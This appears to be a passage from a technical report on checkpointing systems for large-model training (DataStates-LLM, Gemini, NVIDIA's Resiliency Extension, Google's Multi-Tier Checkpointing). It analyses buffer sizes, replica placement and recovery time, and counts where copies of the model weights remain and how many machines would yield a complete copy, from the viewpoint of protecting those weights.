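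DataStates-LLM lost its lead in the recovery tests, where TorchSnapshot restored the 3-billion-parameter model 1.22 times as fast. DataStates-LLM allocates new host memory for every item it reads back, and this took nearly as long as the reading itself. Its restore throughput almost doubled when allocation time was excluded. Restoring evidently did not use the reusable buffer that speeds up saving.

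### How large the buffer has to be

Maurya and colleagues reserve enough memory for a complete checkpoint. They allowed 64 GB per machine in the 2024 tests and 80 GB in the 2026 tests, for shards of 10 to 15 GB on each of four GPUs. A circular buffer could in principle be smaller than the shard, but the last piece could then leave the GPU only after storage had received everything that didn't fit. The wait before the update would be

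wait = (S − B) / F − T, or zero if this is negative

where S is the size of the shard on each machine, B is the size of the buffer, F is the rate at which storage takes data from each machine, and T is the length of the forward and backward passes. For the reference run, S is 75 GB and T is 59 seconds. If the 16 machines share the 2.5 GB/s link equally, F is 0.156 GB/s. The table also gives the wait for a 10 GB/s link, roughly the rate at ByteDance. These are calculations from the formula, not measurements.

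| Buffer per machine | Largest part of the shard it can hold | Wait, 2.5 GB/s link | Wait, 10 GB/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 GB | all | none | none |
| 66 GB | 88 percent | none | none |
| 32 GB | 43 percent | 3.6 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 16 GB | 21 percent | 5.3 minutes | 36 seconds |

With the slower link, streaming saves little memory. Storage receives only about 9 GB from each machine during the forward and backward passes, so the buffer has to hold the other 66 GB. With a 16 GB buffer, training would again stop for most of the 8 minutes. With the 10 GB/s link, a 38 GB buffer would be enough to avoid a wait.

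If storage could accept about 20 GB/s from the whole cluster, it would take the data as fast as the GPUs needed to release it, and a small buffer would be enough. A local drive in each machine, writing at 3.5 GB/s, would also be fast enough. DataStates-LLM can write to local drives, but this would leave another copy of the shard on each machine.

A smaller buffer could still hold a complete copy of a machine's weights, because they take up only 25 GB of its 75 GB shard. If the engine copied the weights as one block, they would all fit in a 32 GB buffer. If it copied them last, they would still be there after the save. A 16 GB buffer is too small for the 32-bit weights, but an intruder who kept reading it throughout a save could still collect them all.

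### How long data stay in the buffer

For recovery, the buffer needs to hold only the part of the shard that has not yet been written to storage, though the data stays in memory longer. Maurya and colleagues describe freeing a region for reuse after its data is written but do not mention erasing it. A 75 GB buffer would therefore keep the old snapshot until the next save, as PyTorch's cached buffer does.

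A buffer larger than the shard can also keep parts of older snapshots. DeepSpeed's setup guide, *DataStates-LLM Checkpointing Engine*, gives 16 GB as an example buffer size, and Maurya and colleagues describe this setting as the size per process. Eight processes on one machine would reserve 128 GB. If each save continues where the last one ended, the eight buffers together would hold the whole latest snapshot plus 53 GB of the one before it.

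### What remains in storage

In the Polaris tests, the engine wrote data straight from host memory to the Lustre file system, which kept the full checkpoint, and left no checkpoint on the local drives. DeepSpeed's documentation lists settings for the buffer size and the interval between saves but none for deleting old checkpoints, so retention again depends on the training program or the operator.

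Retention matters more when saves add little overhead. If the reference run saved every eight steps for 60 days and deleted nothing, it would leave about 10,450 complete sets of weights in storage, taking up 12.6 PB.

### The count for the reference run

Like the PyTorch count, the table assumes a save every 500 steps and ten retained checkpoints. It also assumes that DataStates-LLM writes directly to remote storage and would work with the reference run's ZeRO stage 3, although, according to DeepSpeed, the engine has been tested only with stage 1. DeepSpeed's usual files would also include the 16-bit weights, adding 12.5 GB to each machine's shard.

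| Tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 | 16 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Host memory, 75 GB buffer | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 | 16 | needed for about 8 minutes; remains until the next save, 8.6 hours |
| Host memory, 16 GB buffer | 16 | at most 1/75 (16 GB) | 0 at any one moment | no complete copy | last 16 GB remains until the next save, 8.6 hours |
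| Local drive | 0 | none | 0 | no copy | none |
| Remote storage | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB per checkpoint) | 10; 11 at the end of a save | none: the store has every shard | about 86 hours |

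## Copies in other machines' memory in the Gemini checkpointing system

After a hardware failure, a run that uses PyTorch's `async_save` or DataStates-LLM has to resume from the last checkpoint that reached remote storage, because the staging copy is lost with its machine. Gemini also keeps a copy of each machine's shard in another machine's memory, so a run can lose a machine and still resume from a snapshot a minute or two old. Every machine therefore holds weights from another machine as well as its own.

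### How much time a failure costs

Wang and colleagues judge a checkpointing method by the average time that a run loses to one failure:

average time lost = t_save + I/2 + t_load

Here t_save is the time a save takes to finish, I is the interval between saves, and t_load is the time the machines take to retrieve the latest finished checkpoint. The formula includes half the interval because a failure is equally likely at any point between two saves. It includes all of t_save because a checkpoint records the state at the moment the save began, so even a failure just after a save finishes loses the work done during it. In the paper's example, a run saves every 100 steps and fails at step 310, before the save that began at step 300 has finished, so it goes back to step 200 and repeats 110 steps.

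The interval I is never shorter than t_save, because a new save can't start until the previous one finishes. MT-NLG takes 42 minutes to save at 20 gigabits per second, so its shortest possible interval is also 42 minutes. If retrieval takes another 42 minutes, the average loss is 42 + 21 + 42 = 105 minutes.

Meta lost about as much in a real run, training its OPT-175B model. Wang and colleagues cite figures of about 178,000 GPU-hours wasted on failures, and around 110 failures in two months. With 992 GPUs, that is about 1.6 hours of the whole cluster's time per failure, although this includes all time lost to failures, not only the part due to checkpointing.

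When checkpoints go only to remote storage, the link to that storage limits all three terms. Gemini instead sends its recovery snapshots over the network between the machines, so it can save at every training step, which is as often as the weights change.

### Which machine stores which shard

Gemini keeps m copies of each shard in host memory, including the copy on the shard's own machine. It divides the N machines into groups of m, and each machine sends its shard to the other m − 1 machines in its group. The local copy adds no network traffic, and after a software failure each machine can restart from its own local copy without fetching anything.

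Gemini stores whole replicas instead of using an erasure code, which lets machines recompute a lost shard from a smaller amount of extra data. In a talk on the system, Wang and colleagues said they thought an erasure code would require too much computation, and that host memory was not in short supply.

The choice of partners affects how many failures a run can survive. For four machines and m = 2, the table compares Gemini's groups with a ring, in which each machine sends its shard to the next.

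| Machine | Shards in its memory, group placement | Shards in its memory, ring placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
| 4 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |

Both arrangements use the same amount of memory and network traffic. There are six possible pairs of machines that could fail at once. Group placement loses both copies of a shard only if machines 1 and 2 fail, or machines 3 and 4. Ring placement loses both copies of a shard if any two neighbours fail, which covers four of the six pairs. When both copies are lost, the run has to go back to remote storage.

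If N is not a multiple of m, Gemini adds the leftover machines to the last group and arranges that group as a ring. With m = 2, five machines become one pair and a ring of three, and 4 of the 10 possible two-machine failures would destroy both copies of a shard. A different arrangement could reduce this to 3 of 10, but one machine would have to receive two shards at every save, which would take longer.

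### The chance of recovering from memory

Suppose k machines fail at once and every combination of k machines is equally likely. When N is a multiple of m, the chance that the surviving machines still hold every shard is

P = 1 − (N/m) × C(N − m, k − m) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b machines from a. N/m is the number of groups. C(N − m, k − m) is the number of ways to choose the remaining failed machines after one whole group has failed. The formula is exact for k from m to 2m − 1. With fewer than m failures, recovery from memory always works. With 2m or more, two whole groups can fail together, and the formula counts those cases more than once, so it gives only a lower limit.

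For the reference run, N is 16 and m is 2:

- **Two machines lost:** 8 × 1 / 120 = 6.7 percent, so P = 93.3 percent.
- **Three machines lost:** 8 × 14 / 560 = 20 percent, so P = 80.0 percent.

Both results agree with the paper. The first follows because, after one machine fails, only 1 of the other 15 is its partner. In a cluster of 1,000 machines, the partner would be 1 of 999, so the chance of recovery would rise to 99.9 percent.

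Wang and colleagues report that with three failures the ring's chance is 25 percent lower than group placement's, which implies 60 percent. They seem to have counted each set of three neighbouring machines twice. Counting every combination once gives 62.9 percent for the ring, which is about 21 percent lower, so group placement is still clearly better.

A more serious problem is that machines do not always fail independently. Han and colleagues point out that a rack failure wipes out Gemini's replicas. Gemini's placement algorithm takes only N and m as inputs and groups machines with consecutive numbers. If an operator numbers the machines rack by rack, most partners will be in the same rack, and one rack failure could destroy both copies of several shards. The operator could instead number the machines so that partners are in different racks, but then all replica traffic would travel between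 racks.

If failures are independent, losing both machines in a pair is rare even in a large cluster. Wang and colleagues use a failure rate of 1.5 percent of machines per day, taken from the OPT-175B run. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 machines would have 15 failures a day. If each recovery takes 12 minutes, the failed machine's partner has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of failing during that time. The cluster would lose both machines in a pair roughly once every 530 days.

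### Sending replicas while the network is idle

Peer replicas travel over the same network as the training data, so careless scheduling would slow training. Under ZeRO stage 3, the network is busy while the GPUs fetch weights from one another but has idle periods while they compute, and Gemini sends the checkpoint in these gaps:

1. For about the first 20 steps, Gemini saves nothing and records when the network is idle. The pattern is stable, with a normalized standard deviation under 10 percent.
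2. Gemini shortens each recorded gap by a safety factor and calculates how much data fits in it. Sending a chunk of size s takes α + s/B, where α is a fixed start-up time and B is the network's bandwidth.
3. During training, each GPU sends its chunks to a GPU on the partner machine, where Gemini has reserved a buffer of 128 MB.
4. The receiving GPU copies each chunk to its own host memory, which frees that part of the buffer for another chunk.

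Sending checkpoint data through the partner's GPU lets Gemini schedule it with the same communication library as training data. The buffer has to be small because training uses most of the GPU's memory and leaves no room for a whole 9.4 GB shard. Gemini splits the buffer into four parts of 32 MB, so that one chunk can arrive while the GPU copies another to host memory. Each GPU in the reference run sends about 290 chunks per save.

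Each machine also copies its own shard to host memory in pieces, which Gemini schedules for when the network is busy with training data. If the gaps in training traffic are too short to send the whole replica, Gemini sends the rest after the last gap. This delays the optimizer's update, and Gemini can then save less often to reduce the average delay per step.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of this design with a 40-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on 16 machines with V100 GPUs and a 100-gigabit-per-second network.

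| How the replica travels | Effect on the length of a step |
|---|---|
| All at once, at the start of the step | 10.1 percent longer |
| One large chunk per gap | can run out of GPU memory |
| Small chunks, one buffer of 128 MB | 3.5 percent longer |
| Small chunks, four buffers of 32 MB | almost no change |

The large chunks failed because filling the longest gap, which lasted 1.6 seconds, would have taken a buffer of more than 2 GB on each GPU. With a single small buffer, the sender had to wait for each copy to host memory to finish, so the transfers no longer fit in the gaps.

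### Results on 16 machines

The main tests used the 16 A100 machines of the reference run. Wang and colleagues trained three models with 100 billion parameters each (versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT) for 50 steps with a checkpoint at every step, and for another 50 without any. They found no effect on step times, and the network still had idle time. For GPT-2, a step took 62 seconds and a checkpoint took less than 3. Smaller models on the V100 machines gave similar results.

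The comparison of time lost includes two methods that use only remote storage. One saves every three hours, and the other saves as often as the link allows, which Wang and colleagues give as every nine steps. The table applies the formula to these methods, using the reference run's 8-minute transfer time. Gemini's save counts as taking a full step because its chunks are spread across one.

| Method | Save | Half the interval | Retrieval | Average time lost |
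|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote storage, every three hours | 8 min | 90 min | 8 min | 106 min |
| Remote storage, every nine steps | 8 min | 4.7 min | 8 min | 21 min |
| Gemini | 62 s | 31 s | under 3 s | 1.6 min |

By this calculation, Gemini loses about one thirteenth as much time as the better of the two remote methods. Wang and colleagues report a reduction by a factor of more than 13.

Gemini loses this advantage if both machines of a pair fail. The run would then have to restart from the latest checkpoint in remote storage, where Gemini saves one every three hours. The other 14 machines would still have recent shards in memory, but these come from a later step than the remote checkpoint and couldn't be combined with it, so all 16 machines would have to load the older state.

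### What a restart still costs

The formula leaves out the time needed to detect a failure and restart the training program. Wang and colleagues measured these delays by causing a failure during training.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | 15 s |
| Serializing the checkpoints in memory | 162 s |
| Obtaining a new machine, after a hardware failure | 4 to 7 min |
| Restarting and warming up | 253 s |

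Recovery takes about 7 minutes in total after a software failure and about 12 after a hardware failure, not counting the lost training steps. An operator can avoid most of the wait for a replacement machine by keeping standby machines ready.

A program called the root agent coordinates the recovery. It runs on one of the training machines, checks the others through a shared database, and requests a replacement from the cloud provider if a machine has failed. The new machine takes over the failed machine's number and fetches its shard from the partner. If the root agent's own machine fails, another machine takes over the role.

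Serialization is slow because each surviving machine uses PyTorch's `torch.save` to convert two shards, 150 GB in all, into files that PyTorch can load. That works out to 0.93 GB/s, close to the 1 GB/s that Maurya and colleagues measured for the same function. A faster method, such as the one in DataStates-LLM, could probably remove much of this delay.

These fixed delays reduce Gemini's advantage after a software failure from a factor of 13 to nearly 3. The total loss is about 9 minutes with Gemini and 25 with a remote save every nine steps. But the remote method also stops training for about 81 seconds at every save to serialize the checkpoint, which takes up 14.5 percent of training time even if nothing fails.

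Wang and colleagues report only simulated results for larger clusters. In a simulation of 1,000 machines with 15 failures a day, about 91 percent of the time goes to productive training with Gemini. That is 54 percent more than with the remote method, which implies about 59 percent for the remote method. A rough calculation gives the same figure for Gemini, since 15 failures at 8.7 minutes each take up 131 minutes, or 9 percent of a day.

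The simulation uses the restart costs measured on 16 machines and treats every failure as a software failure, on the assumption that standby machines are available. Restarting 1,000 machines may well take longer than restarting 16, so 91 percent is probably optimistic.

### Tests by other researchers

According to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, outside reviewers ran the published code on four V100 machines that Gemini's developers provided, and reproduced the claims that a cluster of this size could test. This supports the basic mechanism but doesn't confirm the results for models with 100 billion parameters.

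Peer replication can add much more overhead in other settings. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) tested in-memory replication on eight V100 GPUs with several ways of dividing up the training work, and measured overheads from 3.7 to 176 percent. For one common form of data parallelism, the GPUs restored their state in about 17 milliseconds, but this speed matters little when the processes need seconds to re-establish communication. In Gemini, likewise, retrieval takes under 3 seconds and the rest of recovery takes about 7 minutes.

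Aljbab and Barrak used their own implementation, and no GPU had more than 2.7 GB to save. They caution that their absolute figures do not apply to the largest runs. Still, the finding that Gemini does not slow training comes from runs with ZeRO stage 3, and the 100-billion-parameter runs had long steps and a fast network. The finding may not hold for other ways of splitting a model, for which *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing* (2023) reports far higher network overhead.

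### Four shard-sized areas on each machine

Each machine in Gemini has two buffers in host memory, one for the last finished checkpoint and one for the checkpoint in progress. Each buffer has room for two shards, the machine's own and its partner's. The space for all four shards is about 300 GB per machine in the reference run, roughly a quarter of the host memory.

Wang and colleagues do not state this total, but it follows from how recovery works. If a machine fails halfway through a save, the run needs the previous snapshot of all 16 shards. So no machine can overwrite either of its two finished shards until the new ones are complete. The serialization test also shows that each machine has two finished shards in memory. The published code would settle the question, but according to sysartifacts, it was no longer available when the reviewers wrote their summary.

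The two buffers take turns, as the first three saves show.

| Training step | Buffer A | Buffer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | receives snapshot 1 | empty |
| 2 | holds snapshot 1, now valid | receives snapshot 2 |
| 3 | receives snapshot 3, which overwrites snapshot 1 | holds snapshot 2, now valid |

Each piece of a snapshot stays in memory for about two steps, or 124 seconds, before new data replaces it. At the end of each step, both buffers are full, so the cluster's host memory contains two snapshots with two replicas of each, or four complete copies of the weights. The live weights on the GPUs are a fifth copy.

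Each snapshot is short-lived, but host memory always holds one, so an intruder would find recent weights there at any time during training. With PyTorch's uncached staging copy, host memory is free of weights between saves.

### Fewer machines hold a complete copy

Peer replication also halves the number of machines an intruder needs for a complete copy of the weights, from sixteen to eight. Each machine holds an eighth of the weights instead of a sixteenth, so one machine from each pair is enough.

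Recovering a run takes at least one available machine from every group, and so does stealing all the weights. A larger m therefore makes both easier. With m = 4, the reference run could lose any three machines without going back to remote storage, but an intruder would need only four machines, one from each group, to get a complete copy. The buffers would also take up 600 GB on each machine.

An intruder would need at least eight machines to get all the weights under either group or ring placement, but more sets of eight would work with group placement. With eight pairs, choosing one machine from each pair gives 2⁸ = 256 suitable sets. A ring has only two, because the intruder would need every second machine. Even with group placement, an intruder who controlled eight randomly chosen machines would have only a 2 percent chance of getting all the weights.

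### Files and remote checkpoints

After a failure, the surviving machines create further copies by serializing their finished shards, and each produces 150 GB of files. If the failure is in software, all 16 machines do this, and the files contain two complete copies of the weights. If one machine is missing, the other 15 still produce at least one copy of every shard. Wang and colleagues describe no step that deletes these files after the restart, so an operator should check for them after every failure.

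They also don't specify where the files are stored. Unlike the NVIDIA Resiliency Extension, Gemini does not routinely replicate shards to local drives, but a local drive would be an obvious place for files that the same machine is about to load.

A failed machine may hold model weights when Gemini returns it to the cloud provider. If the machine still has power, its memory may contain all four shard-sized areas.

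The checkpoints in remote storage serve other purposes, such as debugging and adapting the model to new tasks, and users manage them themselves. A save every three hours produces 720 checkpoints in a 90-day run. If nobody deletes any, they take up about 866 TB.

### The count for the reference run

The table assumes two replicas, a save to memory at every step, and a 90-day run that keeps all its remote checkpoints.

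| Tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 | 16 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Host memory, own shard and peer replica | 16 | 1/8 of each of two snapshots (300 GB in total) | 2 valid; up to 4 including the save in progress | 8 | about two steps, 124 seconds |
| Files written after a software failure | 16 | 1/8 (150 GB) | 2 | 8 | until someone deletes them |
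| Remote storage | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB per checkpoint) | 720 by the end of the run | none: the store has every shard | until someone deletes them |

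## Checkpoints on node-local drives in the NVIDIA Resiliency Extension

The NVIDIA Resiliency Extension, a package of fault-tolerance tools for PyTorch training programs, can write recovery snapshots as files on each machine's own drive. A run can then resume from a recent snapshot even if every machine has rebooted, whereas a power cut destroys the snapshots Gemini keeps in host memory. The files also outlast the training run, so anyone keeping track of the weights needs to count these copies.

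The NVIDIA Resiliency Extension can save checkpoints to node-local drives, which NVIDIA calls local checkpointing. According to NVIDIA's *Local Checkpointing*, the files can go on a solid-state drive or a RAM disk, which is host memory that the operating system presents as a drive. Each rank writes its own part of the checkpoint, and small groups of ranks can also exchange parts.

Checkpointing to node-local drives predates the NVIDIA Resiliency Extension. *The DEEP-ER project* (2019) measured the overhead of saving supercomputer checkpoints to these drives with the SCR library. Microsoft's Nebula also uses local drives, but Lockwood describes it as copying each checkpoint from host memory to an adjacent machine's drive and then to object storage.

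### Which ranks exchange parts

Two settings control the exchange. The replication factor, F, is the number of ranks in a group, and every rank in the group stores the parts of all its members. A factor of 2 therefore means the original and one replica. The replication jump, J, is the distance between the rank numbers of neighbouring members. For a run with W ranks, NVIDIA defines each group as

n, n + J, n + 2J, …, n + (F − 1)J

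where n = aJF + b, a runs from 0 to W/(JF) − 1, and b runs from 0 to J − 1. W must be divisible by J × F.

NVIDIA's example has 32 ranks, a jump of 8 and a factor of 2. J × F is 16, so a is 0 or 1 and b runs from 0 to 7. With a and b both 0, the group is ranks 0 and 8. With a = 1 and b = 0, it is ranks 16 and 24. There are 16 such pairs, and on machines with eight GPUs each they produce this arrangement:

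| Machine | Own parts | Replicas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ranks 0–7 | ranks 8–15 |
| 2 | ranks 8–15 | ranks 0–7 |
| 3 | ranks 16–23 | ranks 24–31 |
| 4 | ranks 24–31 | ranks 16–23 |

NVIDIA recommends setting the jump to the "failure blast radius", meaning the number of GPUs that fail together. When a machine loses power, all eight of its GPUs fail, so the jump should be at least 8. With a jump of 1, ranks 0 and 1 would exchange parts on the same machine, and replication would double the space used without protecting against the loss of that machine.

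The software might not catch this mistake. It raises an error for replication onto the same machine only when a file of the same name already exists, and each rank writes to a separate folder.

A larger jump can protect against rack failures, which Gemini's placement algorithm doesn't account for. Suppose the reference run has four machines, or 32 GPUs, in each rack and numbers its ranks rack by rack. A jump of 8 pairs machines 1 and 2, which share a rack, while a jump of 32 pairs machines 1 and 5, which are in different racks, so losing one rack still leaves a copy of every part.

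### Saving and cleaning up

All ranks must call the save function together, or the run can hang or run out of memory. With replication on, a save goes as follows:

1. Each rank separates its tensors from the Python structure that contains them. The ranks in a group exchange both, and each rebuilds the parts of the other members.
2. Each rank writes every part to its own folder as a separate file. For step 10, rank 0 begins a file for rank 8's part named `iter_0000010_8_local.dirty.pt`.
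3. When the file is complete, the software removes `.dirty` from its name.
4. After the save succeeds, each rank deletes the files from earlier steps in its folder.

If a save fails while the program is still running, a separate clean-up routine deletes the files for that step.

NVIDIA strongly recommends asynchronous saving. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used the package's asynchronous saves when training a 56-billion-parameter model on 6,144 H100 GPUs.

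### Restarting after a machine is replaced

At a restart, all ranks first call `find_latest`. According to NVIDIA's *BaseCheckpointManager*, this function returns the step number of the most recent complete checkpoint, or −1 if there is none. Each rank then loads its own part, and the software fetches any missing parts from other members of the group.

Suppose machine 2 in the example breaks and a spare takes its place. The spare has no files for ranks 8–15, but machine 1 has replicas of all eight parts and sends them to the spare. Without replication, the local checkpoint would be incomplete, and the whole run would have to load a checkpoint from shared storage.

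NVIDIA's *Usage guide* warns that the number of ranks, the jump and the factor must be the same when loading a checkpoint as when saving it. These settings determine where the software looks for a replica. If someone changed the jump from 8 to 16, rank 8's group would become ranks 8 and 24, but rank 0 would still hold the replica of rank 8's part. If replication is turned off at loading, the software ignores the replicas and may be unable to recover a checkpoint even though all its parts still exist.

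To recover from replicated local checkpoints, a run therefore needs a spare for every machine it loses. If the reference run had to continue on 15 machines, it would have 120 ranks instead of 128 and could not use the replicas. It would need a checkpoint from shared storage, which Megatron's format allows a run to load with the work divided differently.

### Frequent local saves and less frequent shared ones

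Megatron Bridge, NVIDIA's training library built on Megatron Core, has separate save intervals for persistent and non-persistent checkpoints. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing* describes persistent checkpoints as those saved in the main output directory. Non-persistent checkpoints are more frequent and can go to local storage. When a run resumes, the library compares the latest local and shared checkpoints and loads the newest valid one. AMD's *Checkpoint management* lists the same non-persistent interval for AMD's trainer.

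NVIDIA's *Resiliency Features*, a guide to its NeMo training framework, gives an example that saves a checkpoint locally every 10 steps, or every 10.3 minutes in the reference run. If the run saved only to shared storage, every 500 steps as in the PyTorch count, a recoverable failure would lose an average of 4.3 hours of work. Adding the local saves would reduce that to about 5 minutes. Both figures exclude the time taken to save, restart and load.

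NeMo turns replication on automatically for runs with more than one machine, but Megatron Bridge leaves it off by default. The configuration example in NVIDIA's *Resiliency* sets the local directory and the saving method but doesn't turn on replication. An operator who moved from NeMo to Megatron Bridge could therefore lose the peer replicas without noticing.

When GPUs hold duplicate weights, the number of copies depends on the saving method. Megatron Bridge defaults to "fully parallel", which divides the state among the ranks. In this mode, NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.tensor_aware_state_dict* removes redundant data, so the drives should receive one complete copy before replication. With the alternative "atomic" method, duplicates would probably reach the drives too. The reference run has no duplicates to remove under ZeRO stage 3.

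### How fast local saves are

NVIDIA's guides give no timings for local checkpointing, but PyTorch's developers have published timings for a similar system they built with Google. They trained Llama 3 405B on 54 machines with 432 H200 GPUs in total.

| Method | Training time lost per save | Time to finish a save | Time to load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous saves to Google Cloud Storage | 18.5 s | 126 s | 94 s |
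| With cached plans, a background process and pinned memory | 1.5 s | 135 s | 94 s |
| With the same changes, saving locally | 2.3 s | 47 s | 80 s |

Local storage cut the time to finish a save by about two thirds, but loading became only 15 percent faster. The main benefit is therefore that a run can save more often. The time lost per save rose slightly because the local version did not remove duplicates, so each machine wrote larger files. That version relied on data parallelism for its replicas and did not exchange parts during a save; exchanging them would have added time.

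The reference run should gain more from local drives than the Llama run because its shared storage is slower. At 12 bytes per parameter, the Llama checkpoint would be 4.9 TB. Saving it in 135 seconds requires 36 GB/s, while the reference run's link carries 2.5 GB/s.

*Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (Mazzie, 2026), a conference talk for the storage industry group SNIA, compared checkpoint writes on three drives. An older PCIe Gen 4 drive wrote 4 GB/s, and two Gen 5 drives wrote 5.8 and 6.5 GB/s. The Gen 5 drives also used about 28 percent less energy for the whole write. At these speeds, each machine in the reference run would need 12 to 19 seconds to write its 75 GB, or 23 to 38 seconds with a factor of 2. Mazzie gives 1 to 2 seconds as typical for local storage, which the reference run could reach only if each machine wrote to several drives in parallel.

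The software may be slower than the drives. The extension writes its files with `torch.save`, and Gemini's surviving machines took 162 seconds to serialize 150 GB each with that function. At that speed, the extension could still finish well within the 10-minute interval, but not within one 62-second step.

Frequent saves also wear out drives. With a replication factor of 2 and a save every 10 steps, each machine would write about 21 TB a day, enough to fill a 7.68 TB drive nearly three times. Saving at every step, as Gemini does, would raise this to about 210 TB a day. A RAM disk avoids the wear but uses the training machine's memory.

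### Space and copies at different replication factors

NVIDIA requires enough drive space for two parts per rank, one clean (finished) and one dirty (in progress), multiplied by the replication factor. A machine whose ranks save 75 GB of parts per checkpoint therefore needs 150 GB for a replication factor of 1, 300 GB for 2 and 450 GB for 3.

The reference run can't use a factor of 3 because 128 ranks don't divide evenly into groups of three. For that case, the table uses 15 machines, with the same 1.2 TB checkpoint divided into slightly larger shards. The table's figures are for a jump of 8.

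| Factor | Machines | Space needed on each | Files on each between saves | Complete copies between saves | Fewest machines for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 150 GB | 75 GB | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 300 GB | 150 GB | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 481 GB | 241 GB | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 602 GB | 301 GB | 4 | 4 |

As in Gemini, the number of complete copies doubles near the end of a save. A replication factor of 2 also takes up the same space as it does in Gemini.

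### What stays after the job ends or crashes

In NVIDIA's source code, the local checkpoint manager has two clean-up routines, one for successful saves and one for failed saves. Neither runs when the job ends, so the last local checkpoint stays on the drive after a normal finish unless the training program or the cluster's scripts remove it.

A crash between saves also leaves the last complete checkpoint, which the run needs to resume. A crash during a save can leave partial `.dirty` files beside it. If the run resumes, the next successful save deletes files from earlier steps, including partial ones. But a resumed run may first try to save the interrupted step again. That save would fail unless something else has removed the leftover file, because the code does not open a `.dirty` file that already exists.

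Each rank cleans only its own folder for the current session, so several kinds of old file can escape:

- **A replaced machine** keeps its last files, since the ranks that would have deleted them now run elsewhere.
- **A machine with new rank numbers** keeps the folders of its previous ranks.
- **A new job with a different session name** uses new folders and leaves the old ones alone.
- **A run that goes back to an older step** keeps any later local files until it saves beyond that step.

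The trainer loads the newest valid checkpoint, so in the last case it may also load a later local one instead of the older shared checkpoint the operator wanted.

A RAM disk keeps its checkpoint files when a training process crashes or a job ends, but loses them when the machine reboots or loses power. A solid-state drive keeps them through reboots and power loss, so they may still be there when the machine is assigned to another user. Deleting the files does not necessarily erase the data from the drive. Local checkpoints are short-lived only while later saves keep replacing them, although NVIDIA's *PTL Callback support* describes them as "ephemeral".

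### The count for the reference run

The table assumes asynchronous local saves every 10 steps to one 3.5 GB/s drive per machine, with a factor of 2 and a jump of 8. It also assumes the software frees its host memory after each write. Shared storage receives a checkpoint every 500 steps and keeps ten.

| Tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
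|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 | 16 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Host memory, local save | 16 | 1/8 (150 GB) | 2 during a save; 0 between saves | 8 | about 43 seconds |
| Host memory, save to shared storage | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 during a save; 0 between saves | 16 | about 8 minutes |
| Local drive | 16 | 1/8 (150 GB) | 2; up to 4 during a save | 8 | about 11 minutes; the last checkpoint stays until someone deletes it |
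| Remote storage | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB per checkpoint) | 10; 11 at the end of a save | none: the store has every shard | about 86 hours |

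## Memory, peers and bucket combined in Google's and Amazon's managed services

With the NVIDIA Resiliency Extension, the training program writes the local files and exchanges the replicas itself. Google and Amazon each offer a cloud service that does most of this work. The training program saves a snapshot to its machine's memory, and the provider's software then copies it to other machines and, less often, to a bucket (a container for files in Google Cloud Storage or Amazon S3).

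Under either service, the reference run would have about three complete copies of the weights inside the cluster between saves. At the intervals the two companies suggest, the bucket could hold from about fifty to nearly three thousand more. The customer chooses how often to back up and, as far as the documentation shows, has to arrange the deletion of old backups.

### One save in Google's Multi-Tier Checkpointing

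Google's Multi-Tier Checkpointing runs on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), which manages programs on clusters of rented machines. It supports PyTorch on GPUs, and JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, on TPUs (Google's own AI chips). Messer and Kakurin (2025), in *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing*, describe a program called the Replicator, which runs on every machine and moves the data between tiers. A save goes as follows:

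1. The training program writes its shard to a RAM disk on its own machine.
2. The Replicator detects the new checkpoint and copies the shard to the RAM disks of one or more peers.
3. When a backup is due, the Replicators upload one copy of every shard to Cloud Storage.
4. Once every machine has saved the new checkpoint, the Replicators delete older ones from the RAM disks, except for any they are still uploading.

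The upload reads from the RAM disk, so the GPUs don't have to copy their state a second time, and a slow link to the bucket doesn't stop training. A slow link can only keep an old snapshot in memory longer.

For TPUs, Google Cloud's manual, *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing*, recommends a RAM disk 2.2 times the size of the local checkpoint, enough for two versions plus 10 percent. For GPUs with one peer, the factor is 6.6. In the reference run, that comes to 495 GB per machine, or 43 percent of the host memory.

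A machine with one peer stores two shards, its own and its peer's, so 495 GB has room for three versions of both. One version could be complete, one in progress and one still uploading. This is a guess, because Google Cloud does not explain the factor or state how many versions the service keeps. Together, 16 RAM disks of 495 GB can hold at most six complete checkpoints.

A snapshot on the RAM disk can outlast the training job, as NVIDIA's local checkpoints can. The local checkpoints remain when GKE deletes the job's containers, according to *Multi-tier checkpointing*, a guide for MaxText, Google's open-source trainer for language models. Deleting the service's configuration removes the RAM disks.

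### Near peers, far peers and machines that already match

Messer and Kakurin distinguish near and far peers. A near peer has a fast connection to the machine whose shard it stores, but the same fault may disable both. A far peer is in a different group of machines, so copying is slower but the replica is more likely to survive. Using one of each would protect against the rack failures that can destroy both of Gemini's replicas.

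Google's sample configuration gives each machine two peers. The customer can either specify the number of peers and let the Replicator choose them, or name them individually. A customer who wants only one replica could therefore choose a distant machine for it.

With one peer per machine, an intruder could get a complete copy of the reference run's weights from eight machines, as in Gemini. With two peers, each machine would hold three shards, and six machines might be enough.

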